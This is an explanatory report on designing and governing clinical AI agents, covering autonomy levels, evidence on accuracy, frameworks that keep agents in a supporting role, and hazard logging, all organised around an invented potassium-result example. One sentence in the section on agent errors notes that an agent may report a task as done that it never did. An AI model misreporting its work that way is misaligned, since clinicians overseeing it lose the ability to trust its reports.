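# Design principles for the safe use of AI agents in clinical work

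## Clinical AI agents and where they are used

A clinical AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a clinical or administrative goal over several steps, using tools such as record search or order drafting. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text, and by itself it can only produce text. In an agent, the model picks a step, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. This loop continues until the agent finishes the work or hands the case to a person.

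*Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) dates the first wave of medical agents to 2024. By late 2026, hospitals could buy such agents from large technology companies. Anyone who builds, buys or judges one needs a design framework, a written account of what the agent is for, how its parts fit together, what it may do, how people test it and who runs it.

### One blood result, four kinds of software

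In an invented case, the potassium example, a clinic network receives 1,000 potassium results a week. Potassium is a mineral in the blood, and too much or too little can disturb the heartbeat. Fifty of the results are abnormal, and five of those are dangerous. One of the five belongs to a 71-year-old woman whose potassium is 6.3 millimoles per litre; laboratories usually put the upper limit near 5. She takes ramipril and spironolactone, two heart drugs that both raise potassium. But the reading could also be false, because blood cells sometimes burst in the sample tube and leak potassium. Someone has to find out quickly whether her potassium is really high.

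A risk score takes a fixed set of inputs, such as a patient's age, kidney function and potassium level, and returns one number, perhaps a 12% chance of hospital admission within a month. It uses the same calculation for every patient. A doctor still has to notice the number and decide what to do about it.

A doctor asks a chatbot what could be causing high potassium in a patient on ramipril, and it replies with a paragraph. The chatbot has only the patient details she typed, so if she forgets to mention that the patient also takes spironolactone, the answer will probably leave it out too.

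A drafting tool writes a document from material about the patient. ChatGPT for Healthcare, a product for hospitals, has templates for discharge summaries, patient instructions and clinical letters, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Here the tool would use the result to write a message asking the woman to come in for a repeat test. The doctor would then correct the message and send it.

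The agent begins when the result arrives. It searches the record for earlier potassium values and finds 4.6 three months ago. It opens the medication list and sees that the patient started spironolactone five weeks ago. It looks for a laboratory comment about burst cells, finds none, and retrieves the clinic's protocol for high potassium. Then it drafts an order for a repeat test today, a proposal to stop the spironolactone and a message to the patient, and puts all three in the doctor's queue. The agent chooses what to look for next based on what it has just found, which none of the other three tools does.

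Researchers define agents in much the same way. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: it runs in steps whose results affect later steps, it calls on outside tools as needed, it keeps track of the task's state, or it coordinates several modules with separate roles. They exclude static prediction, single-turn question answering and plain text generation. In a short narrative review of clinical agents, Ardic (2026) treats memory as optional and human oversight as a safeguard added for clinical use, not as part of what makes a system an agent. By that definition, the potassium agent is an agent whether or not a doctor signs its drafts. Autonomy alone doesn't make a system an agent either. Fan and colleagues describe an autonomous system for detecting diabetic eye disease that they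 don't count as an agent because it follows one fixed path to one diagnosis.

Any claim about "agents in medicine" depends a good deal on how "agent" is defined. Fan and colleagues include 557 studies in their review. They report that an earlier review by Collaco and colleagues used a restrictive definition and included seven. Different search dates must explain some of the gap, but the definition probably explains most of it.

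### Records, orders and the path to an action

The electronic health record is the software a care organisation uses to store patient data and clinicians use to place orders. An order is an instruction, such as to give a drug, run a test or refer a patient. Once a clinician signs an order, other people and machines act on it, often without further confirmation. For example, the pharmacy dispenses the drug or the laboratory draws blood.

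An agent usually gets access to the patient record through a data interface (API), a set of rules by which one program requests data from another or sends data to it. The common standard for health data is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which divides a record into small units with fixed fields. A test result is an "Observation", with fields for the patient, test, value, unit and time. A prescription is a "MedicationRequest", with a status field that can be "draft" or "active". Anyone with permission to change that field, including an agent, can therefore turn a suggestion into a prescription that a pharmacy will fill.

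Much of a patient's record is in doctors' free-text notes, which are full of shorthand, and Xu and colleagues report that agents which convert such notes into FHIR still have trouble keeping to the format. Xu, Ko and Kvedar (2026) observe in *AI agents in clinical practice* that smaller practices and hospitals serving poorer patients often run older record systems that agents cannot connect to. Computer-use agents can get around this by operating the software on screen, as an employee would. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) describes agents that click, type and move between applications, for example to copy the facts an insurer wants for an MRI scan from the record into the insurer's website.

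Whichever way in the agent uses, its work runs along a chain from information to decision to action. The potassium of 6.3 is information. Stopping the spironolactone is a decision, and the signed order and the phone call are actions. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, divide the chain into five levels:

| Level | What the software does | In the potassium example (invented) |
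|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informs | Shows the earlier potassium values |
| A1 | Advises | Suggests stopping the spironolactone |
| A2 | Prepares an action that a person must authorise for this patient | Drafts the order, which waits for a signature |
| A3 | Acts within set bounds without authorisation case by case | Books the repeat test itself |
| A4 | Manages care autonomously and adapts as it goes | Adjusts her drugs over months |

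The level applies to a task and an action within a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels at once. The biggest change is from A2 to A3, because from A3 onward nobody approves the individual case before the action affects the patient. Up to A2, the agent informs, drafts or proposes, and a licensed clinician decides. The field calls this a supporting role, and most frameworks limit agents to it, mainly for safety and liability reasons.

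### What agents do at the end of 2026

Clinical AI agents are used mostly for paperwork. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 20 people in the United States who develop, install or use healthcare AI, held between August and December 2025. The interviewees named documentation and administration as the areas where agents succeed. Documentation here mostly means ambient scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and write the note. Administration covers billing, scheduling and prior authorisation, the approval that an American insurer requires before it will pay for a treatment.

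One interviewee said that start-ups choose prior authorisation and billing because mistakes there do little harm, but a badly completed authorisation request can delay a scan the patient needs. Xu, Ko and Kvedar report that Cohere Health's software processes more than 12 million prior authorisation requests a year and approves 90% automatically, though both figures come from the company. They add that the same kind of agent could help an insurer find grounds for refusal.

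Health systems are also adopting agents for record search and scheduling. At Ochsner Health, agents continuously review primary care clinicians' patient lists, and Duke Health intends to use agents in cardiology to handle scheduling requests and connect patients to clinical trials, according to *Agentic AI in Dermatology*. Patients may soon use their own agents to schedule appointments. In *Patients’ AI agents are coming for appointment scheduling* (Bruce, 2026), Emory Healthcare's chief AI officer says that health systems will have to block these agents or build their own.

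In November 2026, OpenAI announced that it was developing computer-use agents with CVS Health, Cigna, Abridge and Ambience for authorisation requests, referrals, discharge planning and outreach between visits. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) describes the work as testing. OpenAI also had physicians judge its GPT-6 Astra model on simulated tasks from a clinician's inbox. In one task, the model read a child's fracture notes and weight records, then drafted ibuprofen instructions for the family and a separate chart note. It left the message unsent and the note unsigned. Reviewers rated 99% of the model's actions safe across 325 tasks, according to *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT for Healthcare* (Pennic, 2026). At the same rate, the invented clinic network with 50 abnormal potassium results a week would still get an unsafe draft about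 every two weeks, and a clinician would have to catch it.

Some clinicians also use agents for decision support, where the software suggests a diagnosis or treatment, always subject to a clinician's approval. An interviewee in the study by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, the implants that treat some movement disorders. It cuts the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician reviews the settings before they take effect.

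Agents are still rarely used for autonomous diagnosis, long chains of clinical reasoning, or emergencies that require action within minutes. One interviewee called current systems "0% autonomous". Since January 2026, however, Utah has let a company's agent renew certain prescriptions by itself on a trial basis. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues' conclusion that no fully autonomous AI system exists in clinical care was reasonable in 2025, but it no longer holds everywhere.

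Aránguiz Dias and colleagues report three main problems. First, people in the field do not agree on what "agentic" means, so a developer can call a product a mere tool while marketing it as autonomous. Second, companies advertise far more independence than hospitals allow. Third, the usual tests measure technical accuracy but largely ignore whether the system fits the work. One interviewee gave the example of ordering a wheelchair, which involves nurses, doctors, administrators and many forms. An agent that only fills in the forms leaves most of that work undone.

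The study had only twenty participants, too few to show how common its findings are. Most came from universities, technology companies and research institutions, and only two, a medical student and a nurse practitioner, are listed as clinical end users. Patients and regulators are barely represented. The study is still a useful guide to why hospitals hold back from using agents, because developers and clinicians gave much the same reasons.

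The research literature is large, but little of it tests agents in routine care. Ardic finds that the evidence consists mainly of technical validation, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with few prospective studies, which follow an agent forward in time during routine care. Fan and colleagues reach the same view after reviewing 557 studies, which mostly used public benchmarks, simulations and old records. Xu, Ko and Kvedar graded 29 named agents on a four-step scale of evidence. Twenty were on the bottom step, with no peer-reviewed evaluation, and nine were on the next, which covers early tests and simulations. None reached the top two steps, which require a prospective study in a clinical workflow or a trial with outcomes that matter to patients. Their search ended in October 2025, so a few of the 29 may have moved up since.

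The only solid randomised trials are of scribes, according to *Les agents IA arrivent en médecine. Que faut-il en attendre ?* (2026), a French article for doctors. But a scribe that listens and writes one note is closer to the drafting tool than to the agent in the potassium example. The best evidence in the field is therefore about products that barely count as agents, and it is of little use for judging software that searches, plans and prepares orders.

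### Why an agent's errors are different

A chatbot's mistake produces wrong text, which a careful reader may spot, but an agent may have already sent a message by mistake, filled in a form wrongly or reported a task as done that it never did. The French article describes the doctor's role as changing from reader to supervisor.

Errors also build up over steps. If an agent takes ten steps, each with a 98% chance of being right, and the steps fail independently, the whole chain will be right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Real steps are not independent. A later step sometimes catches an earlier mistake, but an early mistake can also make all the later steps wrong. Aránguiz Dias and colleagues cite an experiment by Bedi and colleagues on medical systems made of several agents. Agents that seldom invented facts when they worked alone did so at rates approaching 14% when joined in a pipeline,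 because errors in earlier steps led later agents to fabricate.

In the potassium example, suppose the agent retrieves an out-of-date medication list. It finds no spironolactone, so it drafts a repeat test for next week instead of today. It also writes in the record that the patient takes no drugs that raise potassium, and the next doctor or agent to open the chart takes that as fact. A reviewer who checks only the message to the patient will find nothing wrong with it.

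The consequences of such an error depend on what the agent can do on its own. Xu, Ko and Kvedar write that a transcription error in an older system leaves a flawed note, while the same error in an agent's workflow can lead directly to medication orders before a clinician steps in. The agent may also repeat the error for every patient it handles that day.

### What a design framework has to settle

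Before the agent opened the record of the woman with the potassium of 6.3, somebody should have defined its task, including whether it handles every abnormal potassium or only the mild ones, and whether it covers patients on dialysis. They should also have settled its architecture, including which steps belong to the language model and which to fixed rules that the model cannot change. They should have decided which actions the agent may take alone, which need a signature first, and which it must never attempt. They needed to decide what evidence would show that it finds the five dangerous results among the fifty, in this clinic and with these doctors. Finally, they should have named who is responsible for the agent on an ordinary weekday, and who is responsible for the patient if it gets the answer wrong.

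## Why most frameworks keep the agent in a supporting role

Several published frameworks cover the questions a clinic would have to settle before an agent opens a patient's record. They differ widely in scope, but nearly all give the agent a supporting role.

### Four frameworks side by side

*Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes an agent through four functions. Planning splits a clinical goal into steps, action carries out the steps with tools, reflection checks the results, and memory keeps the patient's context over time. The paper's main safeguard is bounded autonomy, in which the clinic writes down where the agent may work without asking. The boundary depends on the patients and conditions, the kind of action, and the risk of the decision. For example, an agent that watches patients after surgery may fetch laboratory results and assess trends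 by itself, but it must consult a clinician before it changes a dose or orders a scan.

*Enabling Responsible AI Agents in Healthcare* (Reddy and Snoswell, 2025) presents a six-part framework that is closer to an engineering manual. It covers the choice of language model, its adaptation and tools, hosting, the surrounding software, security and evaluation. In the worked example, an agent at an imaginary specialist clinic chats with patients, ranks them by urgency and books their appointments. Reddy and Snoswell call clinical judgment essential, yet clinicians in their example seem to correct the agent's rankings only afterwards. If the agent ranks an urgent patient as routine, that patient could wait too long for an appointment.

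Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues designed SAFE-AI, a process for small companies without ethics staff (*Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, 2026). It adds ethical checks to the short work cycles in which software teams plan and build. A team worried about gender bias writes the problem on a card, along with the analyses that would reveal it, such as separate error rates for men and women. The card then gets an owner, like any other task. The team should repeat the checks whenever it changes the model.

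Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, propose a layered agent for kidney care. They argue that older tools can add to doctors' workload by predicting kidney trouble and leaving the rest to them. Their agent would act or propose actions within a permitted scope and hand other cases to a clinician.

| Framework | Architecture | Limits on actions | Evaluation | Organisation | Clinician's role |
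|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinc and Ardic | Planning, action, reflection, memory | Written boundaries, hard stop points | Whole tasks completed, limits respected, cases escalated | Audit trail, monitoring after launch | Approves high-impact decisions and stays accountable |
| *Enabling Responsible AI Agents in Healthcare* | Language model, tools, coordinating software | Access rights by role | Speed, stability, triage compared with experts | Security checks, incident response, training | Adds judgment, flags wrong decisions |
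| Nemteanu and colleagues | Left to the developers | Left to the developers | Fairness and performance by patient group | Task owners, repeat checks after changes | Advised on the framework's design |
| Thongprayoon and colleagues | Perception, cognition, planning and control, action, learning | Scope set by the institution | Time to action, safety, patient outcomes | Local policies, learning from overrides | Oversees the agent, takes escalated cases |

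Nobody has shown that following any of the four frameworks makes care safer. Dinc and Ardic acknowledge that no controlled trial has tested their approach, SAFE-AI has not had a pilot, the specialist clinic is hypothetical, and the kidney paper is a roadmap. The case for the clinician's role they agree on therefore depends on the reasons they give for it.

### The American Medical Association's position

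The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because it wants software that adds to what a clinician can do. When the AMA adopted its first AI policy in 2018, its board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with an "irreplaceable human clinician" could advance care "in a way that outperforms what either can do alone".

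The association has since become more specific. Its June 2026 policies treat AI as an assistive tool and oppose letting it make treatment or insurance coverage decisions autonomously, according to Physicians Practice (2026). The AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* describes recommendations that "enhance human expertise, not replace it". The title of the AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* suggests that another new policy denies AI a physician's licence. In August the association published a framework that calls for doctors to remain central to patient care, according to Owens's *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026). Gleeson's *American Medical Association rolls out governance framework for agentic AI solutions* (2026) reports that a governance framework for agents followed in October.

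Ehrenfeld's claim is about performance, so researchers have been able to test it. The policy on licences is about who may practise medicine, so accuracy scores could not refute it. The AMA also represents people whose work is at stake, which is a reason to examine each of its arguments separately.

### Serious errors remain

The most common argument for a supporting role is that language models still make dangerous mistakes. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (Saukkoriipi, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of how researchers get from an error rate to a recommendation. The researchers gave language models the records of 183 patients from one Finnish hospital region who had had breast cancer screening or treatment. For each patient, they asked up to 21 fixed questions, such as which breast the tumour was in and whether drug treatment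 came before surgery. An oncologist had already answered the questions by hand. The best model, Llama-3.1-70B, answered 95.3% of 1,664 questions correctly.

An automatic grader marked the other 78 answers wrong. An oncologist reviewed them and judged that 15 were correct, 15 had errors that didn't matter clinically, and 48 (2.9% of all answers) had errors that did. The researchers also asked each question in a second wording. In 16 cases, about 1%, the model answered one wording correctly and made a clinically significant error on the other. Saukkoriipi and colleagues conclude from these errors that hospitals should use such systems to support clinicians, not as autonomous decision-makers.

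That recommendation is sensible, but the numbers alone don't justify it. Saukkoriipi and colleagues don't say what error rate would be low enough for them to allow autonomy, and they didn't measure how often a doctor searching the same records would make mistakes. The only hint of a doctor's error rate is that the oncologist, who answered the questions twice, two months apart, gave the same answer 87.4% of the time. The researchers dropped the questions whose answers differed, which probably made the test easier than real records would be.

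They also didn't test whether a clinician would catch the 48 errors. To catch one, she would have to check the record herself, which is the work the tool should save her. The recommendation therefore rests on the untested assumption that a 2.9% error rate does less harm with a clinician between the agent and the patient. The invented clinic network has five dangerous potassium results a week, or 260 a year. If the agent made such an error on 2.9% of them, seven or eight a year would be handled wrongly unless the doctor noticed.

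Treatment advice has a similar problem. For *First, do NOHARM* (2025, with tests up to June 2026), Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues built 100 cases from questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Physicians, most of them specialists, rated 4,249 possible actions for benefit and harm. Following the AI's advice to the letter would have risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

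Omissions are hard to catch on review. In the potassium example, the agent might fail to propose an electrocardiogram, the heart tracing that can show whether the potassium is already disturbing the heartbeat. The doctor would see three sensible drafts in her queue and nothing that looked wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking, makes her less likely to look for a fourth.

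Doctors leave things out too. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians working without AI scored 50.5% for adherence to guidelines. They rarely proposed anything unsafe, but they often omitted tests, first-line treatments or safety checks. With AI advice, they scored 70.0%. Nine doctors is a very small sample, but the result suggests that the benefit comes from combining a doctor and an AI that miss different things. It doesn't show which of them should make the final decision.

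### Facts that are not in the record

Suppose the woman with the potassium of 6.3 has been using a supermarket salt substitute, which is largely potassium chloride, and nobody has recorded it. The agent attributes her high potassium to the spironolactone. A doctor who phones her and asks about her diet learns in a minute that the salt substitute is also a cause.

In a clinic, somebody has to notice that a fact is missing before anyone can supply it. Tests of medical AI tend to hide this problem. Wu and colleagues added clarifying information to their cases because a specialist could normally look for it in the chart. They acknowledge that this may have raised the scores of both models and doctors.

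Practical limits are often missing from the record as well. The nine physicians in *Scalable Evaluation* often used only part of the AI's advice. Doctors have to fit care into short visits and scarce specialist appointments, but a language model can list every textbook test without facing those limits. The same paper cites earlier work in which clinicians did better than a conversational AI at making plans practical and cost-effective.

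An agent's lack of facts about a patient is a good reason to involve a clinician who knows her or will call her, but it does little to justify a signature from someone who has never met her. A doctor who signs drafts from a queue without speaking to the patient knows no more than the agent does. The agent can also message the patient to ask for missing facts, such as whether she uses salt substitutes, perhaps more reliably than a hurried doctor would.

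### Somebody has to answer for the decision

Dinc and Ardic write that accountability stays with human clinicians, who have the authority to accept, change or reject the agent's recommendations. A doctor owes duties to the patient, has to explain her decisions, sometimes to a court, and can lose her licence. None of this can apply to a program, however accurate it is.

But the accountable person need not be the doctor who signs. The AMA itself holds that developers of autonomous clinical AI are best placed to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and must accept it, as Nashville Medical News reported. It also holds that an organisation that forces clinicians to use AI takes on the resulting liability. A legislature could turn such principles into law.

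Making clinicians accountable for an agent's work can also be unfair to them. In the title of a 2024 article that Dinc and Ardic cite on accountability, Lawton and colleagues warn that clinicians may become "liability sinks" for AI, meaning people who take the blame for errors they had little chance to prevent. A doctor with 200 drafts to approve before lunch is in that position. Wu and colleagues argue that continuous case-by-case review is neither scalable nor mentally sustainable once AI systems produce large volumes of recommendations. If they are right, the doctor's signature changes who gets sued without making the patient any safer. Holding her accountable helps patients only if she has the time to check the drafts and the power to reject them.

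### Consent and trust

*Enabling Responsible AI Agents in Healthcare* also argues that providers should tell patients what part AI plays in their care, including its limits, and give them an explicit chance to accept or decline. Reddy and Snoswell fear that failures or misuse could damage public confidence in healthcare generally. They offer no survey of what patients want.

This argument implies a duty to tell patients about the agent, whether the agent or a doctor makes the decision. A patient could knowingly agree to let an agent renew her prescription. She could also object to an agent reading her record, even if a doctor signs everything it drafts.

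Patients can use the right to decline, though, only if the clinic can handle the case some other way. In the potassium example, a patient who opts out needs a nurse or doctor to read her result on the same day, so the clinic can't give up all the staff time the agent saves.

### Little evidence on outcomes

*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) is one of the few studies to look at what happened to patients. It followed radiologists in a hospital system who used AI to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled, diagnosis took no longer, and patient mortality did not change. These results are reassuring about the workload, but they don't show that the AI saved lives. The software only reads images, so it isn't an agent.

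*AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine*, a systematic review, describes 102,059 virtual primary care visits in which clinicians picked a diagnosis from the AI's list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians had access to the list when they chose, so the figure measures agreement and is weak evidence of accuracy. Sánchez (2026) argues in *Augmentation or erosion?* that an accurate model doesn't guarantee better reasoning by the doctors who use it.

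Evidence for the supporting role is also thin, as none of these studies shows that patients do better when a doctor approves an agent's drafts one by one. Starting with prior review makes sense because mistakes are easier to undo. A doctor can delete a bad draft before it harms anyone, whereas a wrong order may already have reached the pharmacy. This is a good reason for caution until the trials have been done.

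### Studies in which AI did better alone

The supporting role takes for granted that a clinician with AI does better than AI by itself. In several recent studies she did worse.

*RareLens* (2026), a study of an AI system for rare diseases, measured how often physicians and the system got a case right from beginning to end. The system alone did so in 21.3% of cases, physicians using the system in 10.0%, and physicians without it in 0.8%. The system helped physicians a great deal, but more than half of its advantage over unaided physicians disappeared when physicians made the decisions.

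Wu and colleagues found a smaller gap in a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians. Each doctor wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any tool they liked. The doctors scored higher with AI assistance, but still below the leading models working alone. The chat transcripts show that GPT-5.4 had often suggested an appropriate step that the doctor then left out of the plan, which helps explain the remaining gap.

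Better design helps to some extent. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial, clinicians used a version of GPT customised for collaboration. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 percentage points higher than with conventional resources, and those who used it as a second opinion scored 6.8 points higher. But the teams did not automatically beat the AI alone, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI-written second opinions.

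In October 2026, Revell's *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (2026) reported that Microsoft's diagnostic system was more than twice as accurate as unaided general physicians on complex cases. The system also chose tests with lower estimated costs, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026).

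*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model reached a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, and the difference was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. *AI Consilium* describes a later trial on treatment decisions in which GPT-4 raised physicians' scores, but they took longer, and using it again did not guarantee that they would outperform the model alone. *RareLens* cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which teams of people and AI were on average less accurate than the better of the two partners. Combining them tended to reduce performance when the AI was the better partner.

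The objection is serious because each required signature gives a doctor a chance to spoil a good plan as well as to correct a bad one. If doctors spoil good plans more often than they correct bad ones, patients get worse care because of a rule meant to protect them.

The main reply to these studies is that most of them use written cases, for which somebody has already examined the patient, chosen the relevant facts and typed them out. Microsoft's result comes from a controlled simulation. *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (LaGrego, 2026) examined real diagnoses and found that an AI model beat less experienced clinicians but did not match expert dermatologists. The outcome of such comparisons therefore depends heavily on which doctors the AI is compared with. *RareLens* was the best of three options, but it succeeded in only 21.3% of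 cases, which is far too low for it to act alone.

Another reply is that the doctors barely used the AI. In the study by Wu and colleagues, those who did use it exchanged an average of 1.8 messages with it per case. If they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4 to their own plans, the combined plans would have outscored both the doctors and the model. But a doctor who adopts every suggestion isn't checking them, and in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians sometimes gave up a correct diagnosis for a wrong one from the AI.

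For difficult diagnoses and treatment plans, these replies justify keeping the doctor in charge for now. They are much weaker for a narrow task where the record holds all the relevant facts and the agent has outperformed the people who normally do the work. In those cases, anyone who wants to require a clinician's signature should have to show that it helps.

### Patients who would otherwise get no care

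For a patient who can't see a good doctor, it makes more sense to compare an agent with no care than with a good doctor. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of their 100 cases, a higher rate than for the advice of any language model they tested. On these figures, even the worst model would be better than no answer.

Prior review can create this kind of gap by itself. If the potassium result arrives on Friday afternoon and the doctor doesn't open her queue until Monday, the woman spends the weekend at risk because the repeat test the agent drafted on Friday still needs a signature.

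However, the alternative is rarely "no care." The patients behind these cases already had a primary care doctor, who had thought about the problem and written to a specialist. It would be fairer to compare the agent's advice with what that doctor would have done while waiting for a reply. Patients with no access to clinicians may also be unable to act on advice that calls for an examination or a blood test. The Friday problem has simpler solutions too, such as a rule that sends dangerous results to an on-call doctor. But the argument is persuasive where the shortage is real and the task is simple. Utah's trial of prescription renewals without prior review will be an important test of it.

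### Models are improving quickly

The Finnish study's best model dates from 2024, and far stronger ones exist now. A hospital that bans autonomy in 2026 because of Llama-3.1's errors is using old evidence. Dinc and Ardic expect newer models to overcome some of the technical limits they describe.

Better models don't make the remaining errors easier to find. Wu and colleagues warn that people trust a system more as it becomes more accurate, which makes them more likely to miss a harmful error. Every model they tested also did worse when they changed case details that should not have affected the advice. A clinic therefore can't predict from a high average score on one set of cases how well a model will handle the clinic's own patients and its doctors' shorthand. The measurements should be repeated often as models improve, and a new model should get its predecessor's permissions only if its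 own results justify them.

### Which reasons could expire

Current error rates, missing facts and thin evidence may stop being good reasons to keep an agent in a supporting role. A hospital can measure how often an agent gets one task wrong, let it ask patients questions, and run a trial. Dinc and Ardic would widen an agent's boundaries gradually, after formal validation in a narrow area. If a hospital requires a signature for one of these reasons, it should write down what result would make it reconsider, because otherwise the rule will probably remain after the problem is solved.

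The need for accountability doesn't depend on how accurate the agent is. If an agent were right 99.99% of the time, a patient affected by an error would still need someone to explain what happened, put it right and bear the consequences. Dinc and Ardic expect such management problems to persist whatever the technology. The duty to tell patients about the agent doesn't depend on its accuracy either.

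Still, someone can be accountable for a patient's care without approving every action in advance. In the potassium example, the laboratory's analyser produces 1,000 results a week. No doctor approves each result before it goes out, but the laboratory's director is responsible for all of them. He can take that responsibility because he sets the limits, sees the failures and can switch the machine off. For some tasks, an agent could work under the same kind of responsibility, with people reviewing its actions afterwards instead of beforehand.

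For the woman with the potassium of 6.3, some of the agent's drafts need a clinician more than others. If it books a repeat blood test she doesn't need, she loses an hour and a tube of blood. A clinic could let it book such tests alone once it had measured how often the agent gets them wrong. Stopping her spironolactone is a harder decision, because she takes it for her heart. The right choice depends on how ill she was before she started it, whether she takes it every day and which risk worries her more. For now, a clinician who can also answer for the decision should talk to her about that.

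## Defining the task, its hazards and its legal status

Before anyone builds or buys an agent, the clinic should write an intended-use statement that sets out what the agent does, for which patients and users, and which uses are off limits. For example, the statement might allow the agent to book blood tests but not to stop heart drugs. The clinic should write it first because nobody can list an agent's hazards or work out its legal status without knowing its task.

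### The intended-use statement

In the potassium example, the invented clinic network might write:

| Part | Statement for the potassium agent (invented) |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Prepares the follow-up of abnormal potassium results for a clinician to decide on |
| Users | The network's doctors and nurse practitioners, after training |
| Patients | Adults whose blood test a clinician in the network ordered |
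| Inputs | The result and any laboratory comment, kidney function from the same sample, earlier potassium values, the medicine list, the clinic's potassium protocol |
| Outputs | A draft message to the patient, a draft order for a repeat test and sometimes a proposed change of medicine, all awaiting a clinician's approval |
| Exclusions | Patients on dialysis, pregnant patients, hospital inpatients; blood tests other than potassium; deciding whether a patient can safely stay at home |
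| Urgent results | The laboratory phones the on-call doctor about any potassium of 6.0 or more, or below 2.5, whatever the agent does |
| Failure | If an input is missing or no draft appears within 30 minutes, the result goes to the duty nurse, marked "unprocessed" |

The network excludes dialysis patients because their potassium rises and falls between sessions, so the usual limits can mislead. It excludes other blood tests because someone will eventually propose using the agent for another one, such as sodium, which would need its own statement and testing. The software has to enforce these exclusions because a language model can fail to follow a written instruction.

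The failure line is easy to forget. Before the network had an agent, an unhandled result stayed in the doctor's inbox, where she would probably see it. If the agent takes results out of the inbox and then crashes, they may sit where nobody looks.

A tester given a vaguer statement, such as "supports clinicians in managing electrolytes", couldn't tell which patients to include or what counts as a wrong answer. The United States Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, asks for similar detail. Its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that makers name the intended users and patients, list the required inputs and their quality requirements, and tell the clinician when an input is missing or looks wrong.

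### Scoring the hazards

The hazard log lists the ways the system could harm a patient, with the severity, likelihood, control and owner of each. Medical device manufacturers usually follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks, which defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Each manufacturer chooses its own scales for both and decides in advance how much risk it will accept.

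The invented network grades severity from 1 (inconvenience) to 5 (death). It grades likelihood by the number of patients it expects the hazard to harm:

- 1: fewer than one in ten years
- 2: between one in ten years and one a year
- 3: one to ten a year
- 4: ten to a hundred a year
- 5: more than a hundred a year

The agent handles 2,600 abnormal results a year, 260 of them dangerous. Four rows of the log, scored before any controls, might look like this:

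| Hazard (invented) | Severity | Likelihood | Control | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient: the agent reads another person's record | 4 | 2 | Software matches record number and date of birth before the agent drafts anything | Vendor's lead engineer |
| Missed dangerous result: the agent treats it as routine | 5 | 2 | Laboratory phones the on-call doctor; a doctor checks a weekly sample of "routine" results | Clinical lead |
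| Outdated medicine list: a recent drug is missing | 3 | 3 | Agent compares the list with pharmacy records and shows any mismatch | Lead pharmacist |
| Message sent to the wrong person | 2 for lost privacy, 5 for an unheard warning | 3 for lost privacy, 1 for an unheard warning | Messages go only to the patient's own account; a nurse phones if nobody opens an urgent one within two hours | Practice manager |

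To score likelihood, the network has to estimate how often something goes wrong and how often that hurts someone. Suppose the agent opens the wrong record once in 1,000 results, or 2.6 times a year, and one mix-up in 20 injures a patient. That makes about one injury every eight years, which scores a likelihood of 2. Medicine lists are wrong far more often. If one in ten is out of date, the agent works from 260 wrong lists a year, and even if only one in 100 of those harms a patient, that makes 2.6 patients a year. These figures are guesses, but if the network writes them down, it can replace them with measurements later.

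A misdirected message does two kinds of harm. The wrong person learns something private, which is fairly likely but seldom serious. The patient also doesn't receive the message, which is rarely dangerous but could be fatal. A single score for the row would not reflect both risks.

Many organisations multiply each hazard's severity by its likelihood and deal with the highest scores first, but this can give absurd results. A death once in 20 years (5 × 1) scores the same as a daily inconvenience (1 × 5). The network should require a control for every hazard that could kill, whatever its score.

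ISO 14971 ranks hazard controls. Manufacturers should first try to design the hazard out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings and training last. In the log above, the software match on record number is a protective measure. Relying on the doctor to notice a problem is closer to a warning, and it should never be the only control for a severe hazard, because doctors are bad at noticing what an agent has left out.

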